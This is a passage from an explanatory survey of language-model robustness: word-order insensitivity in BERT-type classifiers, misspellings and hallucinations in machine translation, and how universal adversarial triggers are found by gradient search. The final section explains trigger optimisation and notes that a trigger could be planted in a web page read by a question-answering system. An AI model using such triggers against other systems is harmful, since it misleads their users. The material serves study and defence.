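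Some permutations keep a few neighbouring words together by chance, and models accepted these more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the BERT-type models still accepted 66% of the permutations that kept the fewest neighbouring words together. They also accepted permutations more often when words landed beside the parts of speech that usually surround them in the training data. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models may be partly reconstructing the sentence.

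Two experts in the task labelled 200 scrambled pairs to show how people would do. One labelled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%. RoBERTa would have scored 100%, but only because the sample was made up of permutations it had accepted. A fairer comparison uses the pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal order. On those the experts scored 64.9% and 41.1%, while RoBERTa accepts 70.7% of such permutations on average. The better expert was not far behind RoBERTa, and two people whose scores differ this much can't establish how well humans do.

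### Nine ways to ruin a sentence

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) also tried other kinds of damage. They call a change a destructive transformation if none of the task's labels applies afterward. Four of their nine transformations rearrange words. Another four use the gradient to estimate each token's importance, as input reduction does, then remove or overwrite the least important half, or copy a single important token. The last, PBSMT, uses old-fashioned statistical translation systems. They trained one for each label to turn premises into hypotheses, and it produced ungrammatical text full of phrases typical of that label.

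The table shows results for RoBERTa on MNLI, where Gupta and colleagues altered only the hypothesis. RoBERTa's average confidence on the unaltered pairs was 98.27%.

| Transformation | What happens to the hypothesis | People judged the text invalid | Same prediction | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Words go into alphabetical order | 94.07% | 79.1% | 94.86% |
| Reverse | Words run backwards | 95.59% | 76.9% | 94.15% |
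| Shuffle | Random order, with no neighbouring pair kept | 94.20% | 79.4% | 94.94% |
| CopySort | The sorted premise replaces it | 95.42% | 90.5%* | 97.96% |
| Drop | The least important half disappears | 85.79% | 69.4% | 94.01% |
| Repeat | Copies of an important token replace that half | 100% | 49.7% | 90.46% |
| Replace | Random tokens replace that half | 91.21% | 63.0% | 94.81% |
| CopyOne | One important token from the premise replaces it | 100% | 80.4%* | 94.94% |
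| PBSMT | Output of the translation system replaces it | 79.92% | 57.0% | 95.05% |

The starred figures show how often the model answered "entailment", because a hypothesis copied from the premise has no original prediction to match. That answer is arguably reasonable for CopySort, since putting the words back in order would recover the premise, which entails itself.

In one pair that RoBERTa labelled as entailment, "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". The probability of entailment fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Crowd workers who tried to label transformed pairs got 35% right, compared with 77% on normal pairs. On film reviews they got 49% right, compared with 83%. The figure for reviews is surprisingly low, since many transformed reviews still contain words such as "thrilling", and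 someone who looked for them should have done better than guessing.

Better calibration made little difference. Gupta and colleagues applied three standard corrections for overconfidence, and all three brought the model's confidence on normal text closer to its accuracy. But the share of MNLI predictions that stayed the same under the four word-order transformations fell only from 82.35% to between 80.39% and 81.85%. The design of the network didn't matter much either. Across eleven models, the average share of unchanged predictions ranged from 67.1% to 75.8%, and the highest figure came from a recurrent network, which has to process words one after another.

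### Training a model to reject nonsense

Gupta and colleagues then added a label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa further on normal examples mixed with all nine kinds of nonsense. On MNLI it identified 97.10% of the nonsense, while its accuracy on normal pairs fell from 87.31% to 85.44%. They compared this with entropy regularisation, which Feng and colleagues had used on shortened text, and treated an input as invalid if the model's confidence was below a threshold. That version identified 89.22% of the nonsense, with 86.11% accuracy on normal pairs. A threshold without special training identified only 57.95% of the nonsense.

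These results depend on which kinds of nonsense the model was trained on. A model trained to reject only shuffled hypotheses also rejected 99.64% of the sorted ones and 99.85% of the reversed ones, but it rejected only 32.87% of the hypotheses that had lost half their tokens and 52.25% of those from the translation system. Training with an "invalid" label therefore seems to help a model recognise particular kinds of damage, and may give little protection against unanticipated kinds.

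Sinha and colleagues also tried entropy regularisation, with one scrambled copy of each training pair. $\Omega_{\max}$ on MNLI fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 90.5% to 90.8%. They saw room for improvement because the score was still well above zero. But the classifier has to output one of three labels, and it would score about 32.8% by giving all scrambled text the same one. To score near zero, it would have to avoid the original label almost every time, which it could do only if it could identify that label.

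### Are the models or the tests at fault?

Gupta and colleagues concluded that models which cannot tell sentences from word salad are far from understanding language. Sinha and colleagues denied that the models "know syntax" in a systematic, humanlike way. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, attributed more of the problem to the tests. They used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks on which several models had already outscored people.

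The researchers took examples that BERT-type models had labelled correctly, half with each label, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. In five of the six two-label tasks, between 75% and 90% of the predictions stayed the same. The exception was CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell to 50.69% on that task because the models marked nearly every shuffled sentence as unacceptable, including those that had been ungrammatical to begin with. So the same pre-trained networks do detect scrambled word order when fine-tuning trains them to.

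Pham and colleagues also found that models classifying sentiment often rely on a single word instead of word order. In their sample, the review's sentiment matched that of the word that contributed most to the decision every time when that word was positive and 94.4% of the time when it was negative. They estimate that one word per review is enough to label at least 60% of the test set.

For QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the models match words between the two texts. RoBERTa, a Transformer, has 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Fifteen of them specialised in linking similar words, such as "manage" and "managed". Switching off those 15 reduced accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.54% (chance is 50%), while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 96.96%.

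If scores on the tests depended on word order, a model more sensitive to it should score higher. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two words swapped, then fine-tuned it as usual. Its predictions became much more sensitive to shuffling, but its average scores hardly changed. They rose by about one point on RTE, a small inference task, and by 0.13 on a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, and fell by 0.28 on film reviews.

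RoBERTa also does almost as well on normal text when it is fine-tuned only on scrambled text. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on shuffled MNLI examples, and its accuracy on normal ones reached about 97% of the usual level. When Sinha and colleagues scrambled both sentences in each training example, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.7%. These models had learned from ordinary text in pre-training, so they may still have used word order at test time, but the scrambled examples could not have taught them to use it.

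*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) removed much of that advantage by scrambling the pre-training text too. After fine-tuning, the resulting models did almost as well as ordinary ones, which the paper attributes largely to statistics about which words occur together. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, by Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), found two problems with this conclusion.

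The scrambled text still held clues to normal word order. Whole words were shuffled before being split into tokens, so the fragments of each word stayed in sequence, and short sentences often kept some neighbouring words together by chance. A simple classifier using the internal representations of a model trained on this text could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time. The figure was about 81% for an ordinary model and about 50% for one with no information about position.

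The gap also depended on the benchmark. The model pre-trained on scrambled text scored an average of 3.3 points below the ordinary one on GLUE, and 8.1 points below it on a group of tasks that depend more on context. Some of these tasks involve working out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". A model needs the word order to tell who did the explaining. Two of the datasets with the largest gaps had been filtered to remove examples that a model could solve with shortcuts.

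Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, explain why word order seldom matters in ordinary test sentences. Nearly everyone would guess who chopped what from just the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped". The researchers therefore tested sentences in which the words are misleading, such as "The onion chopped the chef". They trained small classifiers (probes) to tell subjects from objects using BERT's internal numbers for each noun. In the early layers, the probes mostly classified each noun by its usual role. In the later layers, they correctly identified "onion" as the subject of "The onion chopped the chef" and the object of "The chef chopped the onion", although the two sentences contain the same words. GPT-2 gave similar results.

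Even if a probe shows that the network holds the information, a fine-tuned classifier may ignore it. Pham and colleagues' best evidence of this comes from swapping two nouns, which keeps the text grammatical but often changes its meaning. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" After a swap, 86.9% of predictions stayed the same on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and 94.31% stayed the same on QNLI. The objection that the task has no right answer for gibberish doesn't apply to these inputs, which are still grammatical.

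Both sides therefore seem to be right about different things. Pre-trained networks represent word order, but the benchmarks rarely require it, and fine-tuned classifiers mostly don't use it. Better tests would help show what a network can do, but a classifier trained on the old benchmarks would still confuse the two questions about smoking. Harder tests don't settle the matter by themselves. On ANLI, an inference dataset designed to be difficult for models, RoBERTa accepted only 39% to 48% of the permutations of pairs it had labelled correctly. But its accuracy there was 46% at best, so many of its correct labels may have been lucky guesses, which shuffling would easily change.

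### What do recent language models do with scrambled text?

There seems to be no published test of whether large language models of 2025 and 2026 reject scrambled sentences or answer as if nothing were wrong. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) discusses how well language models tolerate changes in word position, but for scrambled sentences it relies on the work of Sinha, Pham and their colleagues.

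*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models internally represent the same set of sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases. It dropped to 0.22 when one received scrambled versions, about the same as for plain word lists. Scrambling made hardly any difference in the first layer but a larger one in deeper layers, much as Papadimitriou and colleagues had found with BERT. Recent models evidently process scrambled and normal sentences differently, but they could still give the same answers to both.

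Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested whether models can repair scrambled text when asked to. A scrambled sentence often has several valid repairs, so they used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. They gave twelve models all 23 wrong orders of each expression and asked for the original and its meaning. Without worked examples or written reasoning, the models restored between 12% and 31% of them, with GPT-4o at 23%. People restored between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the script. Written reasoning usually helped, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%, but one small model got worse.

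The models often gave a plausible meaning even when they failed to restore the correct order. One Chinese idiom, literally "topple state, topple city", describes a woman of extraordinary beauty. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, received its characters in the order "city, topple, state, topple" and wrote that the phrase refers to the fall of a country and its cities, and that people use it for disastrous failures.

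## How does damaged source text break machine translation, and does it still?

Scrambling the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning, yet most of the classifiers described above still gave the same answers. Translation systems had the opposite problem. When the damage was inside the words, people could still read the text, but the translation was often useless. Belinkov and Bisk showed this on leading systems of the time, and most later research on the subject starts from their results.

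Their finding was unwelcome because those systems were supposed to be good at unfamiliar words. Earlier systems had a fixed vocabulary and could do little with words outside it. Newer ones read single characters or parts of words, so they could often translate a word they had never seen by using its stem and ending. Researchers could reasonably hope that this would work for misspelled words too.

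### Five ways to damage a word

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems on translating transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Each system had an encoder, which turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the translation piece by piece. The first, char2char, reads and writes single characters. The second, Nematus, works with parts of words, which byte-pair encoding builds by merging letters that often occur together. The third, charCNN, which Belinkov and Bisk trained themselves, treats words as units but computes each word's embedding from its letters.

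They damaged the source text in four artificial ways. A swap exchanges two neighbouring letters in each word but leaves the first and last alone, so "noise" becomes "nosie". "Middle random" shuffles everything between the first and last letters ("nisoe"), and "fully random" shuffles the whole word ("iones"). A keyboard error replaces one letter in each word with one from an adjacent key ("noide").

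They also wanted errors that people really make, but they had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations. They compiled lists of misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories for French, from Wikipedia and language learners' writing for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. They used these lists to misspell every word in the test that had an entry. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

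| Source language and system | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
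| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

In French and Czech, shuffling the middle letters did about as much harm as a swap. The scores near zero for fully random words are the least surprising, because people struggle with those too. The keyboard errors are more informative because they change only one letter in each word, yet they reduced Nematus's score on German to 0.61, well below its score for swaps.

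The systems also failed in different ways. When Belinkov and Bisk gave them the German version of the scrambled-letters joke, Nematus copied most of the words into its output unchanged. Char2char wrote that Cambridge was "one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten", and then repeated the phrase. CharCNN produced text about crude oil and recycling. A reader who knows no German would see at once that Nematus had failed, but might mistake parts of the other two outputs for clumsy translation.

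The test with natural errors was much harsher than ordinary text, replacing 41% of the French words, 40% of the German and 51% of the Czech. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) used the same kinds of error lists but varied the share of words replaced. Its German system scored 34.20 BLEU on clean text, 32.73 with errors in 2.4% of the words, 27.93 with errors in 9.7%, and 12.49 with errors in 39.4%. At each level, the system lost roughly 0.6 of a BLEU point for each percent of words misspelled. One estimate puts the misspelled share of English words in a collection of Reddit posts at 2.18%. At that rate the average loss would be a little over one point, although an individual sentence could still lose an important word.

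### Why one wrong letter does so much harm

A system like Nematus, which works with parts of words, splits a misspelling into unfamiliar fragments. If its vocabulary contains "noise" as one unit, "nosie" might become "no", "s" and "ie", whose embeddings are unrelated to the meaning of "noise". Peters and Martins (2024) measured this effect in a later system of the same general kind in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*. English words took 1.25 units on average when spelled correctly, and 2.71 when each contained a keyboard error.

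Systems that read characters avoid this problem, since "nosie" and "noise" contain the same five letters. But CharCNN and char2char both apply filters to sequences of letters. CharCNN passes 1,000 filters along each word, and each filter responds to patterns in a stretch of six letters. Swapping the two middle letters of a ten-letter word alters all five of its six-letter stretches, so a small change in spelling can change the word's embedding a great deal.

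This sensitivity to letter order helps a system recognise stems and endings in clean text. But clean text rarely spells one word two ways, so a system trained on it gets little evidence about which spelling differences to ignore. The same charCNN design could learn to translate scrambled words once its training text contained them, so the fault was at least partly in the training.

### Correcting the text or changing the system

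The simplest remedy is to correct the spelling first. Belinkov and Bisk tried this with Google Translate and Google's own spell-checker, accepting the first suggestion for every error. On French, natural errors had cut the score from 43.3 to 16.7, and spell-checking raised it to 21.4. On German, the score fell from 38.7 to 18.6, then rose to 25.0 with spell-checking. On Czech, spell-checking lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often listed many possible Czech word forms, so its first suggestion was presumably often wrong. A person choosing among the suggestions would have done better, but someone who needs a translation from Czech usually doesn't know enough Czech to choose.

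Another remedy is meanChar, the letter-averaging model mentioned earlier, which ignores letter order. It scored 34.26 on French and 27.53 on German, whether the text was clean or scrambled. That was some 7 to 8 points below charCNN on clean text but far above it on scrambled text. Ignoring letter order does not help with errors that change the letters themselves, and keyboard errors reduced the French score to 4.27. On Czech, meanChar scored only 3.73 even on clean text, which Belinkov and Bisk suggest may be due to the language's complex word endings.

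Training on damaged text worked better. They replaced charCNN's training text with a damaged copy of the same size and tested the result on every kind of damage. These are the German scores:

| Training text | Clean | Swap | Fully random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Swap | 32.66 | 34.76 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 13.37 |
| Fully random | 33.65 | 33.44 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
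| Keyboard | 32.87 | 10.13 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural | 25.79 | 8.20 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
| Fully random, keyboard and natural mixed | 31.29 | 30.93 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Each model handled the kind of damage it was trained on and little else, except that training on fully random words also helped with swaps, but not the reverse. Training on a mix, with one of three kinds of damage applied to each sentence, gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points. The model trained on this mix got about half of the scrambled joke right. Its translation began "According to a study of Cambridge University, it doesn't matter which technology" and recovered the point about the first and last letter.

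Belinkov and Bisk examined the filters the models had learned. A filter that gives nearly equal weight to each of its six letters in effect averages them, as meanChar does by design. The model trained on fully random words had learned such filters. The models trained on keyboard or natural errors had learned much more varied ones, and the model trained on the mixture fell in between. So the network could learn to ignore letter order, but apparently only when the training text made that order useless.

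The good scores from training on natural errors need some discounting because the training and test errors came from the same lists. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so the model had probably seen most of the test misspellings before and could have learned them as extra vocabulary. The training text also used a misspelling for every word on the lists, so the model rarely saw those words spelled correctly. This may explain why it lost 9 points on clean text.

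In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, training on artificially damaged text hardly prepared translation systems for real errors they hadn't seen. The best German score on natural errors after purely artificial training was 15.59, compared with 14.02 after training on clean text. Of about 40 German errors they examined, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% omitted letters, which none of their artificial methods did.

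Karpukhin and colleagues added what was missing. During training they left 60% of the words intact and damaged 10% in each of four ways: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting one, and swapping two neighbours. They chose the damage afresh on every pass through the data, and used natural errors only for testing. On the test text with the most natural errors, the German score rose from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss the errors had caused. French recovered 28% of its loss and Czech 21%, and scores on clean text moved by less than one point. Deletions mattered most, since leaving them out of training lowered the German score by 8.38 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.27. Karpukhin and colleagues think that deletions and insertions help because they shift the distances between letters, which trains the filters to handle letters in unexpected places.

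The benefit did not extend to social media. On Reddit posts, the same training lowered scores by half a point in one translation direction and raised them by half a point in the other. These posts contain fewer misspellings than people tend to assume. Much of their difficulty comes from new words, slang, emoticons and deliberate short forms. One such form, "catho" for the French "catholique", is too far from the standard spelling for random letter changes to imitate.

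### When a small error produces an unrelated translation

BLEU averages over a whole test set, so it doesn't show how badly individual sentences can go wrong. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* that their English-to-Chinese system gave a good translation of a sentence about the American organisation Republicans Abroad. When they dropped a few letters, so that the sentence began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", the system produced a fluent Chinese sentence about website administrators' right to keep or delete comments. Researchers call this a hallucination, a translation whose content is detached from the source.

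Katherine Lee and colleagues devised the usual test for such cases in 2018. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used a simplified version in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They first translated a normal sentence and kept it only if the translation scored above 0.09 against the human reference on an adjusted form of BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. Then they added one word at the start of the sentence, the position Lee and colleagues had found most reliable, and translated it again. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it scored below 0.01 against the system's own first translation.

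A BLEU score of 9 is a low threshold, so the first translation may itself be poor. The second threshold is much stricter, because two translations that score below 1 against each other share almost no sequences of words. A slightly odd first word shouldn't change a translation that much. But the test only shows that the output changed drastically, and doesn't check the new translation against the source.

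Raunak and colleagues suspected that these failures affect sentences that the model has memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten small models on different random selections from 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. Each pair was therefore in the training data of some models and missing from that of others. The memorisation value of pair *i* is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ in the training data}] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

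where $M_i$ is the overlap between a model's translation of the sentence and the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over models. If models that trained on a sentence score 0.95 on it and the others score 0.10, its value is 0.85. An ordinary sentence has a value near zero because a model can translate it from what it learned elsewhere. Among the most memorised pairs were a string of "mjam, mjam" with the translation "gobble, gobble" and a rule about adding odd and even numbers.

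They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and tried 30 common words in front of each. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences. The memorised sentences produced hallucinations in 431 of 3,000 attempts. The model may have learned each of these sentences as a single pattern with a fixed translation. An extra word would then break the match, and the model may have seen too few similar sentences to work out a new translation.

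The size of the gap depends on how one measures memorisation. The figures above use overlap in letter sequences. With BLEU the result was 42 sentences against 2, and with exact matches to the reference it was only 8 against 4. All the test sentences came from the training data, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a new sentence would cause the same failure.

Translation models can also hallucinate on undamaged sentences, and Raunak and colleagues traced some of these hallucinations to errors in the training data. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs, about 12% of the enlarged dataset, in several arrangements. In one, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times as the translation of unrelated German sentences. The resulting model hallucinated on nine of 21 test sentences, eight times by copying a training sentence exactly. In another, 21 German sentences each appeared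 with 1,000 unrelated translations, and the model often got stuck repeating phrases. Ordinary testing would have missed both problems, because on a standard test set the first model scored only 0.4 BLEU points below a model trained without the mismatched pairs, and the second scored slightly above it.

### Does the system stop using the source?

A translation system chooses each word by looking at the source sentence and at the words it has already written. One explanation of hallucination is that the source loses its influence, so that the system simply continues its own output. Xu and colleagues tested this on the hallucinations they had produced by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a word. They used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the credit for each output word among everything that went into it. At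 output step *t*,

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

where $R_t(x_i)$ is the share of source token $x_i$ and $R_t(y_j)$ is the share of the earlier output token $y_j$. If the explanation were right, the first sum would be smaller in hallucinations. In fact it was slightly larger.

What differed was how the source's share was distributed. In a good translation, the weight moves between source words as the output proceeds. In hallucinations it was concentrated on a few words, mostly near the beginning, and stayed on them from step to step. On their measure of this lack of movement, fluent hallucinations scored 2.16 standard deviations higher than the good translations of the same sentences, and repetitive ones 3.16. (The network's attention weights, a cruder indicator of influence, pointed the other way for the fluent ones.)

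Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, nevertheless detect hallucinations by looking for a low total contribution from the source. They divide the credit with a different method, ALTI+, and cite earlier research in which it clearly separated detached translations from others in human-labelled examples. The two results may not conflict, because Xu and colleagues caused their hallucinations deliberately, while these came from undamaged sentences. In either case, most of the source sentence has little effect on the translation.

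### How much better are newer systems?

Peters and Martins gave the same damaged sentences to four systems that had similar scores on clean text. OPUS is a set of small models, each trained from scratch on one language pair, and is the closest of the four to the systems Belinkov and Bisk tested. NLLB is a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages. Tower is an open large language model with 7 billion parameters, adapted for translation. GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's general-purpose model, tested in a version from late 2023.

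They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words and scored the translations with COMET, a neural network trained to judge translation quality. For each system they fitted a straight line to the decline:

$$\mathrm{COMET}(p) - \mathrm{COMET}(0) \approx \beta p$$

where *p* is the share of damaged words. The slope β is the number of points the system would lose if every word were damaged. For German to English, the results were as follows.

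| System | Clean score | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Keyboard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 88.24 | −65.80 | −54.17 | −35.17 | −64.46 |
| NLLB | 89.31 | −18.20 | −16.51 | −4.02 | −20.17 |
| Tower | 89.62 | −28.54 | −19.34 | −4.13 | −29.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.64 | −4.36 | −6.55 | −1.36 | −9.17 |

The systems' scores differ by only 1.4 points on clean text, but OPUS loses about 15 times as many points as GPT-3.5 when every word has a swap. Swaps in every word are an extreme case. On the fitted lines, swaps in a tenth of the words would lower OPUS's score by 6.6 points and GPT-3.5's by about 0.4. The weakness that Belinkov and Bisk found was therefore still present in small conventional systems in 2024, while GPT-3.5 was mostly free of it in this translation direction. GPT-3.5 did less well when translating from Korean, where swaps in every word lowered its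 score by 20.89 points.

It is unclear what made the difference. None of the open models used a technique designed to make it robust. Size and the number of languages may matter, since OPUS has at most 235 million parameters and one language pair per model, but they don't seem to explain everything. When Peters and Martins swapped letters in English text for translation into French, a 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model held up almost as well as the larger NLLB model, while M2M, which is also multilingual and has 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Misspelled text in the training data may be part of the answer, but GPT-3.5's results can't settle the matter because nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training data contained.

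The advantage carries over to real messages, though it is smaller. Peters and Martins used social media posts, mostly from Twitter, paired with cleaned-up versions. In the English originals, 6.9% of the words were non-standard. Translating the original posts into German instead of the clean ones lowered OPUS's score on an automatic quality estimate by 6.54 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.15.

Spell-checking has improved since Google's checker failed on Czech, but robust systems no longer need it much. A corrector built on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters raised OPUS's English-to-French score by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words were damaged, but it slightly lowered GPT-3.5's score. On Reddit posts, it made even OPUS's translations worse overall, because the posts had few misspellings and it sometimes changed correct text.

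The errors that more robust systems still make are harder to notice. As the damage to the French text increased, NLLB and GPT-3.5 translated it less well but continued to write fluent English, so a reader can't rely on awkward wording to spot a bad translation.

### Where the weakness remains

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families in 12 languages. Their program adds typos that imitate typing on each language's own keyboard. It makes errors more often in long words, never changes the first letter, leaves numbers alone, and swaps neighbouring letters only if different hands type them. In most of the languages, people judged these typos more natural than errors made without regard to the keyboard.

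In one of their comparisons, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 35.35 for translation on four languages when the text had 10 typing errors per 100 words, and 29.68 when it had 70. Errors taken from Wikipedia edits lowered the score more, from 35.20 to 22.47 over the same range, though some of those edits replace a word with one that means something else. Typing errors did more damage on school mathematics problems, where the same model's score fell from 53.80 to 38.80. Translation now seems to be one of the tasks that errors affect less, perhaps because a misread word spoils only part of a translation but can ruin a whole calculation.

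The effect of errors depends heavily on the input language. Averaged over translation, mathematics and the other tasks, 10 errors per 100 words lowered the Gemma models' scores by 1.5% in German, 2.8% in French, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but not at all in English. The Qwen models' scores fell by 17.5% in Bengali. The Russian result is surprising because there is plenty of Russian text to train on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the Latin alphabet itself is an advantage. Larger Gemma models lost proportionally less than smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, so these results may understate what the leading commercial systems of 2026 can do.

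Hallucinations caused by damaged text had become rare in the larger multilingual systems by 2023. Guerreiro and colleagues took English sentences that five systems all translated well, damaged them by misspelling words, changing capitals and inserting words, then had the systems translate them into 31 languages. For the five languages with the most training data, neither GPT-3.5 nor any of the three M2M models hallucinated. For the seven with the least, average hallucination rates were between 0.06% and 0.30%. GPT-3.5 also failed in ways the other systems did not, such as answering in the wrong language or replying that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Asking it again usually produced a proper translation.

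In languages with little training data, failures on undamaged text are the bigger problem. When Guerreiro and colleagues translated clean Wikipedia sentences between such languages and English, the three M2M models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of cases on average. The medians were between 1.4% and 2.9%, so a few very bad language pairs account for much of that average. Hallucinations were more frequent when translating out of English, while Zhao and colleagues found that typing errors do less harm in that direction. These findings can both be true because models handle misspellings best in a language with plenty of training data, but this doesn't help them write in a language with very little.

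Larger models reduced the problem only slightly. A version of M2M with 12 billion parameters averaged 11.2%, compared with 15.2% for one with 418 million. SMaLL100, an even smaller model trained from the largest one, averaged 2.4%. Its developers had used the same amount of training data for every language pair, which reduces the bias towards well-supported languages. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that its short decoder also helped by making it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. Although SMaLL100 hallucinated less, its translations were not always better.

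Some hallucinations in these languages were also toxic, including more than one in eight of those in Tamil, where the same toxic sentences appeared as translations of several unrelated English ones. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for these sentences among the reference translations in the web data that the models' developers had used to build the training set. Large language models haven't ended the shortage of data either. In *Lius*, Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026) still had to train a specialised model for Kupang Malay, a language with about 5.3 million speakers in Indonesia. It outscored general multilingual models by 10 to 13 points.

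## How is a universal trigger found, and why does it fool classifiers and question answering?

A universal trigger is one fixed string meant to push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input in a dataset. Wallace and colleagues used a program to choose words that would make a particular model fail, unlike the misspellings that broke translation systems, which were random or came from real writers. Once someone has found a trigger, other people can use it without access to the model or any knowledge of how it works. They could paste it in front of a film review, or into a web page that a question-answering system will read.

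### How the search picks words

The central idea comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which looked for the single letter in a news story whose change would most mislead a classifier. It estimated the effects of all possible changes at once from the gradient, much as input reduction does for deleted words, instead of running the model once for each letter of the alphabet at each position. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

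Replacing whole words is harder because it usually changes the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. Wallace and colleagues avoided this restriction by adding words in front of the text instead of changing it.

They wanted one string for the whole dataset, so they searched for the trigger with the lowest average loss:

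$$\min_{t_{\mathrm{adv}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\, f(t_{\mathrm{adv}};\, t))\big]$$

Here *t* is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $t_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the trigger, and $f(t_{\mathrm{adv}}; t)$ is the model's output for the two joined. The loss is the same −log *p* as in training a classifier, but *p* is the probability of $\tilde{y}$, a wrong label the researchers chose. If the inputs are favourable reviews, $\tilde{y}$ is "negative".

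Averaging the loss favours strings that work across all the examples. Suppose one string gives "negative" a probability of 0.6 on each of two favourable reviews, for an average loss of 0.51. Another gives it 0.99 on one review and 0.1 on the other, for an average loss of 1.16. The search would keep the first string, which fools the model on both reviews.

It starts from a neutral string such as "the the the", puts this in front of a batch of reviews, and computes the average gradient of the loss for each of the three embeddings. If *e* is the current embedding at one position, the best replacement $e'$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ is, by estimate,

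$$\arg\min_{e' \in \mathcal{V}}\; (e' - e)^{\mathsf{T}}\, \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$$

This multiplies the change in each number of the embedding by the rate at which the loss changes with that number, then adds the products. Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the current embedding is (0, 0) and the gradient is (1, −2). A candidate word at (1, 1) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. Another at (−1, 0.5) scores −1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. The second has the lower estimated loss, so the search ranks it higher.

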